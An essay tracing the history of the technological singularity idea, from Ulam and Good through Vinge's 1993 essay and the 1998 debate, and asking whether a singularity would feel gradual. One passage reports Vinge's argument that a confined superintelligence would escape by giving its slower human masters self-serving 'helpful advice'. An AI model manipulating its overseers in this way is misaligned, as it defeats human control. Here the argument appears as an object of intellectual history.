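# Would a Technological Singularity Feel Gradual to Those Living Through It? The History of an Idea

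## What a singularity is, and what it means to call it smooth

The technological singularity is a proposed period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes faster than people can follow or foresee. Since the 1990s, writers who expect it have disagreed about how it would feel. Some describe a break after which the old life is plainly over, while others describe a run of fairly ordinary years, each with somewhat more change than the last. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, took the gradual side in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is one smooth curve.

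That is an odd thing to write about a singularity, because mathematicians and physicists use the word for places where smoothness fails. Writers borrowed the word repeatedly over several decades before it came to describe a smooth curve. It is a separate question whether we can infer from the shape of a curve what it is like to live through the change it describes.

### Where the word came from

Histories of the idea usually start with one sentence in a long obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to create game theory and the modern computer. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) after von Neumann died in February 1957. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the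 history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on.

The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. It is also a paraphrase, so nobody can tell which of the two men chose the word. Both would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no single value, not even infinity. Ulam may not have meant it that strictly. If he did, the image is of a future that nobody can predict from the trend, rather than one in which something grows without limit.

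A few years earlier, von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an article for *Fortune*, had described a crisis that would probably deepen until 1980 and whose outcome nobody could predict. The industrial revolution had kept accelerating and was running out of room on Earth. Von Neumann argued that earlier acceleration had done less damage because most time scales depend on human reaction times and habits. Faster technology had therefore done little to shorten the processes of trade, politics or migration, and had instead extended them over more territory in the same time. If that is right, people could live through a great acceleration without their daily lives speeding up to match, at least until the territory ran out. On whether people could cope, he thought the most hopeful answer was that the species seems able to come through such tests "after varying amounts of trouble".

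The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society in an unimaginable way.

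Good did not specify how fast this loop would run. Parts of his paper suggest an abrupt change. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, doubling the budget might be enough to build an ultraintelligent one. Other parts suggest a more gradual change. Until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership. And when he considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, he answered that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition". Good also took for granted that each improvement would make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Without that, a machine that can design a better machine need not lead to an "explosion".

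Ulam's sentence and Good's argument give different causes for a singularity, though they are often quoted together as if they made the same point. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that did most to spread the term, Vernor Vinge noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, without superhuman minds.

### The centre of a black hole and its edge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable answer. For example, 1 divided by x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Singularities also appear in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), measures of the curvature of spacetime grow without bound near the singularity of a standard black hole, and the path of anything that falls in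 ends after a finite time. Physicists have not agreed on a strict definition of a singularity. Many take the infinities as a sign that the theory is breaking down, and doubt that anything in nature is infinite. The technological metaphor raises a similar doubt, because a technological singularity might be an event in the world or only the point where someone's forecast stops giving usable answers.

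An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing, not even light, can return. It is different from the singularity. A woman who falls through the horizon notices nothing unusual. Her watch ticks as before, and no measurement she could make on the spot would show her where the horizon is. But an observer at a safe distance receives her light signals at longer and longer intervals. She seems to freeze just above the horizon, and the observer never sees her cross.

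Writers on technology borrow both ideas. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* records the earliest use of the word in this sense in a short piece by Vinge in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which compares the coming transition to the knotted spacetime "at the center of a black hole". Altman opens his essay by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon". In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten uses both ideas within a few paragraphs, describing the singularity as a "cultural event horizon" and also as a term for growth rates that go to infinity.

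The horizon of a black hole is a better image for a gradual singularity than the centre, because it suggests a crossing that nobody inside would notice, while the centre suggests a breakdown that nobody could miss. The image is not comforting, since someone who crosses the horizon unaware cannot return, and the singularity is still ahead of her. It also fits technology badly in one respect, because a distant observer sees her slow down, while people who apply the image to technology generally expect outsiders to see rapid change.

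The images reflect separate theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three: accelerating change, in which new technology speeds up further progress; the event horizon, in which minds above the human level make the future strange; and the intelligence explosion that Good described. Yudkowsky argued that modest versions of these theories support one another but strong versions conflict. Someone who extends a smooth trend in computing to the year 2099 claims to predict a future that is unpredictable under the strong event-horizon thesis. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion thesis. A consistent account of a smooth singularity therefore cannot simply combine the attractive parts of each theory.

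### Growth by doubling

The smooth curve is nearly always exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its current size, so it always takes the same time to double. Felten's example is a bank account that earns 1 percent a year. The balance doubles in about 70 years and doubles again in the next 70. Computing capacity followed the same kind of curve, but faster. Under the rule of thumb known as Moore's law, it doubled every 18 months, which over fifty years made 33 doublings and a roughly ten-billionfold increase.

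The table starts from a quantity of 1.

| Doublings so far | Size now | Added in the latest doubling | Size five doublings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 33,554,432 |

Suppose someone at the tenth doubling draws the curve on a scale that suits the present. Five doublings earlier, the line is at about 3 percent of its current height, near the bottom of the page, and five doublings later it is at 32 times its current height, far above the top. Someone at the twentieth doubling draws the same picture with larger numbers on the axis. Altman's description is therefore correct for every exponential at every date, including the savings account if it grows for a few centuries.

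A finite-time singularity is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so that its formula, unlike that of exponential growth, reaches infinity at a definite date. If the doublings took ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on, infinitely many of them would fit into twenty years.

### Four things that "smooth" can mean

A writer who says the singularity will be smooth from the inside may be making any of four claims, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

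The continuity claim is that progress, plotted on a chosen measure, has no jumps. Data can settle whether this is true, at least for a given measure and a given interval between readings.

The perception claim is that people who live through the change experience it as gradual. A graph of computing power cannot establish this, because whether they do depends on memory, attention and expectation, and on which people one asks.

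Another claim, the no-marker claim, is that nobody can pick out a moment as the singularity's arrival. On the weak reading, people cannot identify the moment while they are living through it, though historians might find it afterwards. On the strong reading, there is no such moment. The event horizon comparison supports only the weak reading, because the horizon is real even though the falling woman cannot detect it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his remarks on "singular points", where "an imperceptible deviation" determines which of two valleys a traveller will descend into.

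The last claim, manageability, is that people and institutions will cope with the change as it comes. This is the claim with practical consequences, and the one the other three are most often used to support.

How gradual a child's growth seems may not reveal whether it is continuous. *Interactions between Growth of Muscle and Stature* reports that shortly before puberty a child grows about 0.15 millimetres a day, or more than five centimetres a year. Parents who see the child every morning don't notice the change, but a grandmother who visits each summer does. Yet growth that seems gradual to the parents may actually happen in jumps. Some researchers report that infants grow in short bursts, with no growth at all during 90 to 95 percent of the time. The finding is contentious, but if it holds, a day of real growth must add roughly a centimetre, since infants gain 0.6 to 0.75 millimetres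 a day on average in their first year. *A novel approach to the analysis of human growth* points out that such jumps show up only over short intervals, so doctors who measure a child every few months would never see them.

Inflation can produce the reverse. Prices that rise by 50 percent every month follow a smooth exponential with a doubling time of less than two months. The series has no jumps, yet every shopper in the country would feel the change within days. People can still name a starting point on a smooth curve. Economists customarily date a hyperinflation from the month in which prices rise by more than 50 percent. A defender of the no-marker claim can fairly object that this threshold is arbitrary, but it is still useful, and people could set a similar one for machine ability.

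Whether people can cope with a change is a separate question from whether it is continuous or feels gradual. At 3 percent inflation a year, prices double in about 23 years, slowly enough that a pensioner on a fixed income might not notice much between one winter and the next. But after those 23 years the pension buys half of what it did, and the pensioner cannot pay for heating, even though the change was continuous, felt gradual, and no particular day marked it. In France, by contrast, every price jumped on 1 January 1960, when one new franc replaced a hundred old ones. Everyone noticed, but the government had announced the date in advance and people managed, though many went on counting in old francs for years.

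Some definitions of the singularity rule out a gentle one. A character in Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, describes it as the time when the effort to keep up with change "will overwhelm us". Under that definition, nobody could live through a singularity and find it manageable. If the singularity is only a time when technology changes faster than people can follow or foresee, it could still feel gradual. People can lose track of how their world works and still experience the change as a series of small adjustments, much as the pensioner did.

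## Vernor Vinge: a break beyond which forecasts fail

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego for most of three decades and won several Hugo Awards for his science fiction. He presented his 1993 essay on the singularity at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In the abstract, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The essay contains an argument about speed and an argument about understanding, and the second can hold even if the first is wrong.

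### From four routes to a runaway

Vinge began with four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. People might become so closely linked to machines that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He drew confidence from this variety, since any one would be enough.

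The first three routes need better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge based his date largely on that trend. Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his own deadline from shifting over time, Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

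Vinge never changed his predicted range. In notes from 2003, which appear in the annotated version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found it reasonable. In 2008 he stood by the 2030 limit, barring catastrophes, and in a talk to AI researchers he kept the same schedule (Vinge, 2010). He died in 2024, six years before the range ended. The range was for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, not for when ordinary life would become strange.

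Vinge then compared machines with the evolutionary past. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant in the real world and discards the failures. People can test ideas in their heads. Someone who wants to cross a river can imagine a raft sinking and design a better one before building anything. Vinge argued that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. A machine that ran such mental trials much faster would shorten the time scale again, and Good's loop of machines designing better machines would shorten it further. The change might therefore come "in the blink of an eye", and developments that people had thought were a million years away might arrive within a century.

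With this analogy, Vinge infers a second speed-up from a single earlier one. Thinking is faster than natural selection when a person knows enough to predict the result, as with rafts and rivers. When nobody does, even a fast thinker must wait for the crop to ripen or the patient to recover, and these slow steps limit the overall speed, much as von Neumann had said of trade and politics in 1955. A cleverer mind may need fewer trials, as good experimenters do now, but Vinge gives no way to estimate how many fewer.

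Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He returned to this scene in his essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and others, 2008), a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, a research group is testing variations of its theory when one experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. He expected such speed partly because of the Slammer worm, a piece of malicious software. In an interview from the same year, published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he recalled that the worm had reached nearly every machine open to it in about 20 minutes. Because the worm only copied itself, it is poor evidence that a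 mind can improve as fast as software can spread.

### What a goldfish cannot follow

Vinge thought a singularity would differ from ordinary progress in kind, not just in speed. He explained why most fully to *Wired*, in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, Vinge suggested, he would understand it within a day or two of explanation and would probably enjoy himself, but no explanation could make a goldfish understand it.

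Twain could not have predicted the modern world any better than the goldfish could. Inventions have always had consequences that nobody foresaw, but people could understand them afterwards. Vinge claims that people will no longer be able to do so when the inventors are more intelligent than they are. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side".

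A goldfish that had lived through the thousands of years between the first towns and the first stock exchange would not understand shares, and it would do no better if the same history had taken a million years. For the same reason, the smoothness of a curve showing computing power or output does not matter to Vinge's argument. The break he had in mind lies between the minds that make the changes and the minds that try to follow them. He could fully accept the claim that the curve is continuous, and in effect he did, since he used a steady hardware trend to date the break.

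In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) took from mathematics only the idea of a place where "some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there need go to infinity. He took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The fact that exponential growth stays finite at every date is therefore no objection to his view.

A weaker part of the case is the assumption that some mind could exceed ours as far as ours exceeds a fish's. Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is something more, which he found hard to specify. He approached it by asking whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The evolutionary argument is mostly about speed, so on its own it supports only the weak kind.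 A person with enough time could in principle follow a weakly superhuman mind by reading its notes. The goldfish argument depends on the strong kind, for which the essay offers little besides comparisons with animals. Vinge wrote of the weeks after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

Unlike goldfish, people also have language and writing, and can learn a hard subject in steps from someone who already knows it. Perhaps a superhuman mind could teach us about its affairs in the same way, which would make our position more like Mark Twain's than a goldfish's. We could then understand those affairs in principle, but this would be of little use if the lessons took longer than a lifetime or the subject changed faster than we could learn it.

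Oddly, the goldfish argument is compatible with the claim that a singularity would feel gradual to those living through it. A goldfish in a garden pond sees the same water and the same hand with the food while the household acquires electricity, then television, then the internet. People who understood nothing of the changes around them might likewise find their days calm. Vinge also needs the argument about speed to conclude that people would feel a break.

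The goldfish argument does give reason to doubt that people could manage a singularity, because the fish depends on whoever owns the pond. Vinge wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could keep it confined. If you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over years of your own time you would surely find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free. Building strict rules into the machine would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and he expected competition between companies and armies to favour the rivals.

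### The wall in the fiction

Vinge reached the idea partly through writing science fiction. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and he reported in the essay that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years in the future, but careful extrapolation now led to it soon, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to someone other than humans. Ten years earlier, in an *Omni* passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces, he had written that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, so that "the world remains intelligible".

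These writers extrapolate for a living, so their testimony deserves some weight. But novelists also need characters whom readers can recognise, so part of the wall may come from the demands of fiction. Some writers tried to get past it anyway. Vinge called Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from the 2010s to the 2070s, probably the most courageous attempt. He noted that by the last decades Stross no longer seriously claimed to describe what such a world would be like.

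Vinge himself left the event out of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The novel depends on "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops. As Jo Walton (2009) explains in *Murder in deep time*, everyone on Earth suddenly disappears except the people inside bobbles, who come out to an almost empty planet. They disagree about what happened. The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 study of science fiction and technology, lists alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war among their theories, and quotes the one that prevails. According to this explanation, nearly every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence, and some decades later they could achieve any goal anyone could state without contradiction. Fifty years after that there would still be striving, "but not what we could understand".

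Growth in the novel is exponential for as long as anyone can describe it, and the break comes when the people describing it can no longer follow. The explanation is also a reconstruction by someone who missed the event. Everyone who went through it is gone, so nobody can report whether it felt sudden.

### What he allowed the other side

Vinge's essay lists symptoms of an approaching singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Other creative fields would run into the trouble that science-fiction writers already had. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When Vinge started writing, an idea took decades to sink into the culture. By 1993 he put the lead time at about eighteen months, though he allowed that his imagination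 might simply be ageing. In 2008 he borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do are land and the machines are a rising sea, which had reduced a continent to an archipelago by the end of the twentieth century.

All this describes a gradual approach. Vinge expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace before the singularity arrived, but thought the arrival might still be "a great surprise". His 2005 notes compare the warning signs of a very fast transition to those of an avalanche, which can tell a skier that a slope is dangerous but not when it will slide.

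Vinge also described what failure would look like. In the 2003 notes he named software as the strongest argument against a singularity, because engineers might have all the computing power they needed but be unable to organise it. He proposed a half-serious law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount, so the 33 doublings of Moore's law would bring only linear progress, in 33 equal steps. The symptoms, according to the 2005 notes, would include the failure of large software projects and demand for hardware that lags behind Moore's law. When Kevin Kelly offered him a trip through time in a 1995 interview for Wired's *Singular Visionary*, Vinge chose fifty years forward, which he thought long enough either to see the singularity or to learn in detail why it could not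 happen.

Vinge conceded more about pace. The 2005 notes allow for a slow transition that takes years, with its beginning and end "a matter of debate", and he plainly hoped for that version. He told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the subject found a transition of a hundred hours or so unbelievable. In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further, writing that the singularity would be "a period, not an event" and suggesting that it might happen without our noticing. In his essay for the same report, Vinge agreed that this was possible if humanity and its networks together became the superhuman being. There might then be no explicit evidence of the singularity, and people could go on arguing about whether it had happened. For this route, he accepted the weak form of the no-marker claim. He thought the singularity would be harder to deny in a world of intelligent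 everyday objects, because that world would be palpably strange.

Vinge's largest concession was that the singularity might be intelligible to those who took part in it. At a conference in 1982, around the time he first used the word "singularity" in this sense, he met the roboticist Hans Moravec, who accepted everything except the word. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and perfectly clear to a participant, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge retold the story for decades and did not try to refute Moravec's point. He told Orban that if people become more intelligent along the way, his claim about unintelligibility "may be a moot point". In 2010 he wrote that for such people the singularity might be "as transparent and navigable as past technological revolutions", and in the *Wired* interview he limited his claim of unintelligibility to "the likes of you and me".

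The remaining claim is about unenhanced observers and anyone forecasting from before the change. Vinge also doubted that living through the change would be as comfortable as Moravec made it sound. In his 1993 essay, he worried that the first people to amplify their intelligence would form a "rather sinister elite", with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition behind them. He also thought that a mind that kept growing might lose touch with the person it had once been. He compared that person to the fertilised egg he had himself grown from, which he did not think understood him, though he was sure he understood it as well as it had ever understood itself.

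## The 1998 debate: a surge and a horizon that moves

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a critical examination of Vinge's idea. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely tested any one point. He invited 34 people to comment. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Kevin Kelly were among those who did not, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to each. Anyone could then join the discussion for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to extend human life and intelligence through technology. Most of the later arguments for a smooth singularity already appear in these exchanges.

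In his replies, Vinge defended less than his critics expected, reducing his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither claim is about speed, though Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast. He repeated that nothing need become infinite. When Peter McCluskey, one of the commenters, asked for a new name for the singularity, Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

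### What would hold a superintelligence back

Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, had no doubt that machines would one day think as well as people, but he did not believe that superhuman intelligence would follow almost at once. He argued that a human-like mind running at high speed would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for the results of its experiments. More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not found a way to raise it. He also argued that a community of researchers who divide up a problem can match one very fast thinker. He thought the step to superhuman intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

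More's other argument is more relevant here. "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously," he wrote, "the effects on the world will be continuous." To change anything, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to work mostly at their pace, and would speed up the whole economy only by a fraction. Physical changes would also take time, unless advanced robots and nanotechnology had arrived first. A few superintelligences would make little difference, and millions would bring fast but continuous improvement. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

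His evidence was the office computer. Businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to show only in the previous few years, after companies reorganised their work around the machines. This is a good example of delay, but it was caused by people having to change how they worked. A company staffed by machines from the start would have no old habits to change. Vinge similarly told another commenter, Anders Sandberg, that he expected new technology to be so superior and so easy to install that even owners with huge investments in older equipment would have to adopt it. More's argument holds only while superintelligences depend on slower partners, and he did not estimate how long that would be.

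A surge is not necessarily gentle, either. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a later conversation, More called it an "unprecedented break from the past" that would still not be mathematically instantaneous. He expected it to be extremely fast "historically, if not subjectively", with people becoming posthuman in stages and at different times. Very long lives, for example, would probably come before superintelligence. This supports the continuity claim, but for the perception claim it only suggests that a change in stages might not feel as fast as historians would later judge it. In 2025, More published an essay called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In its sequel, *The Non-Singular Singularity*, he summed up the earlier essay as an account of how economic and other non-technical factors would slow AI's practical effects.

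Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, compared these obstacles to friction. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular once someone adds "a simple resistive term". In the simplest equation for a swing, pushing in time with its motion sends it higher for ever. Adding a friction term makes the height level off. Benford's friction consisted of glitches, power failures and the hostility of envious people. Such friction rules out infinite growth, which Vinge had never claimed, but if there is very little of it, progress could still be uncomfortably fast.

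Benford also thought that most of humanity would not take part. If a small group moved beyond everyone else's view, the rest would "barely be aware". They would notice little because the change was happening to somebody else, so this claim does not depend on the change being gradual. Benford did not explain how people so unaware would also become the "outraged humanity" from whom the small group would need protection. He believed the group would keep depending on everyone else for physical power, but Vinge expected it to have its own infrastructure soon. If Vinge was right, the bystanders might notice nothing and have no say in what happened to them.

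Hanson questioned the self-improvement loop itself, arguing that improvement gets harder because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who keeps making herself 1 percent smarter, and they assume the task never gets harder, so her intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. He countered that teachers start with the most valuable concepts, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design.

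The result depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose the engineer's first 1 percent takes a month, and she works faster in proportion to her intelligence. The table shows roughly how many months each doubling of her intelligence would take.

| Difficulty of each further 1 percent | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 51 | 25 | 13 |
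| Rises by 1 percent each time | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Rises by 2 percent each time | 100 | 200 | 400 |

If the difficulty stays the same, infinitely many doublings fit into 101 months, which is a finite-time singularity. If it rises by 1 percent with each improvement, growth is exponential, and if it rises by 2 percent, growth is close to a straight line. Hanson's examples give good reason to expect some increase in difficulty, but they all concern human learners and engineers, so we can't infer from them how fast the difficulty would rise for a machine redesigning itself.

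On the mailing list, Hanson raised a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then an ardent advocate of the singularity. Yudkowsky had imagined computers taking over the research that doubled computer speed every two years. After one doubling they would need only a year for the next, then six months, and so on to infinity. Hanson replied that he would not expect the doubling time to halve if the number of people doing this research doubled next year. Yudkowsky said he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and that machines that were smarter, not just faster, would make the change more abrupt.

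In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) thought historical trends suggested that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about 150 years. Later that September, he told the list he had never said a singularity wouldn't happen, only that its proponents had not clearly defined it or coherently argued for it. By 2008, in his *IEEE Spectrum* essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

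### Fog in place of a wall

Hanson's other complaint was about the "opaque wall" of Vinge's 1993 essay. He thought foresight has no sharp limit but "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He rejected the comparison with goldfish because a goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. In his view, a creature with general language has crossed a threshold and can understand the general nature of a greater mind if someone explains it. He also argued that groups of people understand things that none of their members could understand alone.

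Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer. He still intuitively favoured unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. A vast unconscious system would supply what the conscious part experienced as extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, because much of their own thinking is unconscious too.

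A wall stands at a particular place, so a forecaster can ask when we will hit it. A driver in fog never reaches the point where her view ends, so fog is a natural image for a singularity with no marker. But if she doubles her speed, she has half the time to react to whatever appears, so Hanson's fog offers little support for the manageability claim.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate ideas in Vinge's concept. Verticality is an extremely rapid rise in the speed of technological development. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability means that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether a singularity required them all, or whether superintelligence and very rapid technological progress would still count as one if people had foreseen the results.

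Bostrom objected most to the claim that the world after a singularity would be unpredictable, which he called a mental block. If people could know nothing about that world, they would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one. He thought some predictions were possible. For instance, a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values would know something about the world it would create. He added that people might predict a good deal about such a world without being able to imagine what living in it would be like. So a correct forecast could still leave open how the change would feel.

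Of Bostrom's three ideas, only verticality conflicts with a gradual singularity. A superintelligence could develop over a century, and the world it made could be unpredictable beforehand, without a sudden change in anyone's lifetime. Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and supported this with his 1993 essay's comparison between thought and natural selection.

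That did not satisfy Hanson, who told the list that the central issue was now timing. He said most thoughtful people would accept that in a billion years our descendants might build minds and worlds we can hardly imagine, but Vinge thought this likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he found that history did not fit this claim. Growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth.

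Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking for their speed to matter. He also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. New ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back. Hanson replied that growth had long worked this way, with more ideas available than anyone could put to use. If so, slow adoption would protect most people from the full speed of invention. But Finney warned that shear strain often ends in catastrophe, and smooth growth so far doesn't rule that out.

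Damien Sullivan, one of the thirteen commenters, imagined an extreme case in which humans dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities "while an economist was observing nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". The continuity claim would be true as measured by GNP, but no humans would be left to find the change gradual.

### A horizon tied to the observer

Alexander Chislenko, who was designing an economy of software agents, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon". A horizon, he said, implies an observer, many possible points of entry and "an ever-elusive position". He no longer expected a single moment at which development would speed up infinitely or break. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could not follow the world, and that a future with more and smarter machines would confuse them about as much as the present did.

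Chislenko also distrusted dramatic growth curves. People pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, he wrote, and then see all history as a preparation for it. He said they had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then the expansion into space, though they turned to computers before it had time to slow. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge conceded the pattern but thought computing was a special case, because powerful hardware is plausibly connected with superhuman intelligence.

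Chislenko thought people would see familiar things altered beyond recognition, which looks much like destruction even when the changes are improvements. He proposed that people give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. Few people would find this easy, but someone who managed it might experience the change as continuous.

On 16 September 1998, Michael Lorrey extended the idea of the horizon in a message to the list headed "Re: Singularity: Vinge responds". He argued that although the singularity seems to come closer to someone extrapolating Moore's law, approaching it also amplifies our intelligence, so we can see further ahead, and at every stage we still consider ourselves ordinary humans. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future," he concluded. "It will NEVER be reached." Kevin Kelly published an essay with the same central claim eight years later.

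An hour later, a member posting as den Otter disagreed. He wrote that if the singularity begins with the first superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed point in time, perhaps thirty years away, and he thought this definition was more useful. Lorrey had compared the singularity to the gap between internet users and people in less technological societies, who he thought might already find the internet incomprehensible. Den Otter rejected the comparison because both groups are the same species and share basic human traits, while a superintelligence would be like an alien form of life.

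Both men could be right, because Lorrey was talking about the limit of foresight and den Otter about the first superintelligence. A ship never reaches its horizon, but its captain can record the day it crosses the equator. Lorrey's argument shows that the limit of foresight is a poor marker because it moves with the observer. It does not establish the strong no-marker claim, that no other moment would serve. But if machines overtake people in one skill after another over several decades, the date of den Otter's marker will also depend on where someone sets the threshold for superintelligence.

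Lorrey's argument is also weak because it assumes that observers' abilities grow with the pace of progress. In the 2002 conversation, More described a prediction horizon that gets closer in years as progress accelerates, while its date probably continues to move further into the future. This is possible only if foresight shrinks by less than a year each year. Suppose a forecaster can see 20 years ahead in 2000 and 15 years ahead in 2010. Her horizon has moved from 2020 to 2025. If she can see only 5 years ahead in 2010, it has moved back to 2015. If she kept losing a year and a half of foresight every year, she would have none left a little over 13 years after 2000. To prevent this, her own abilities would have to grow or progress would have to slow.

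Lorrey acknowledged that people too many software generations behind would become obsolete in their careers and culture, but he was sure there would always be "niches and reservations" for them. Den Otter replied that he was "not so sure". Emmanuel Charpentier, who joined the exchange the next day, agreed with Lorrey that everyone is always walking towards a horizon, and thought each field of knowledge had its own. But he admitted that the change might look like doom to him too if it came very quickly or violently, or if he and his descendants had no part in it.

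People trying to keep up with the leaders might have the hardest time. J. Maxwell Legg, another contributor, compared the process to riding with his local hunt. A few horses always pulled away, the main group followed, and others went through the gates or came on foot. When the leaders stopped for a drink, almost everyone caught up. Legg said he knew from experience that the most exhausted riders were those at the front of the main group, who kept trying to overtake the leaders. If technological change works the same way, people close enough to the front to see how fast it is moving may find it less gradual than those well behind.

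Vinge agreed on 19 September that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" suggested changes like those of the past, which the flexible human mind could absorb. "Horizon" also implied that the person who set out was the same one who arrived. Vinge doubted this for changes as large as an embryo's growth into a child, or for minds whose parts could split and merge. His doubt could undermine any claim about how a singularity would feel from the inside, because such claims assume that the same person is there before and after.

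### Vinge's odds

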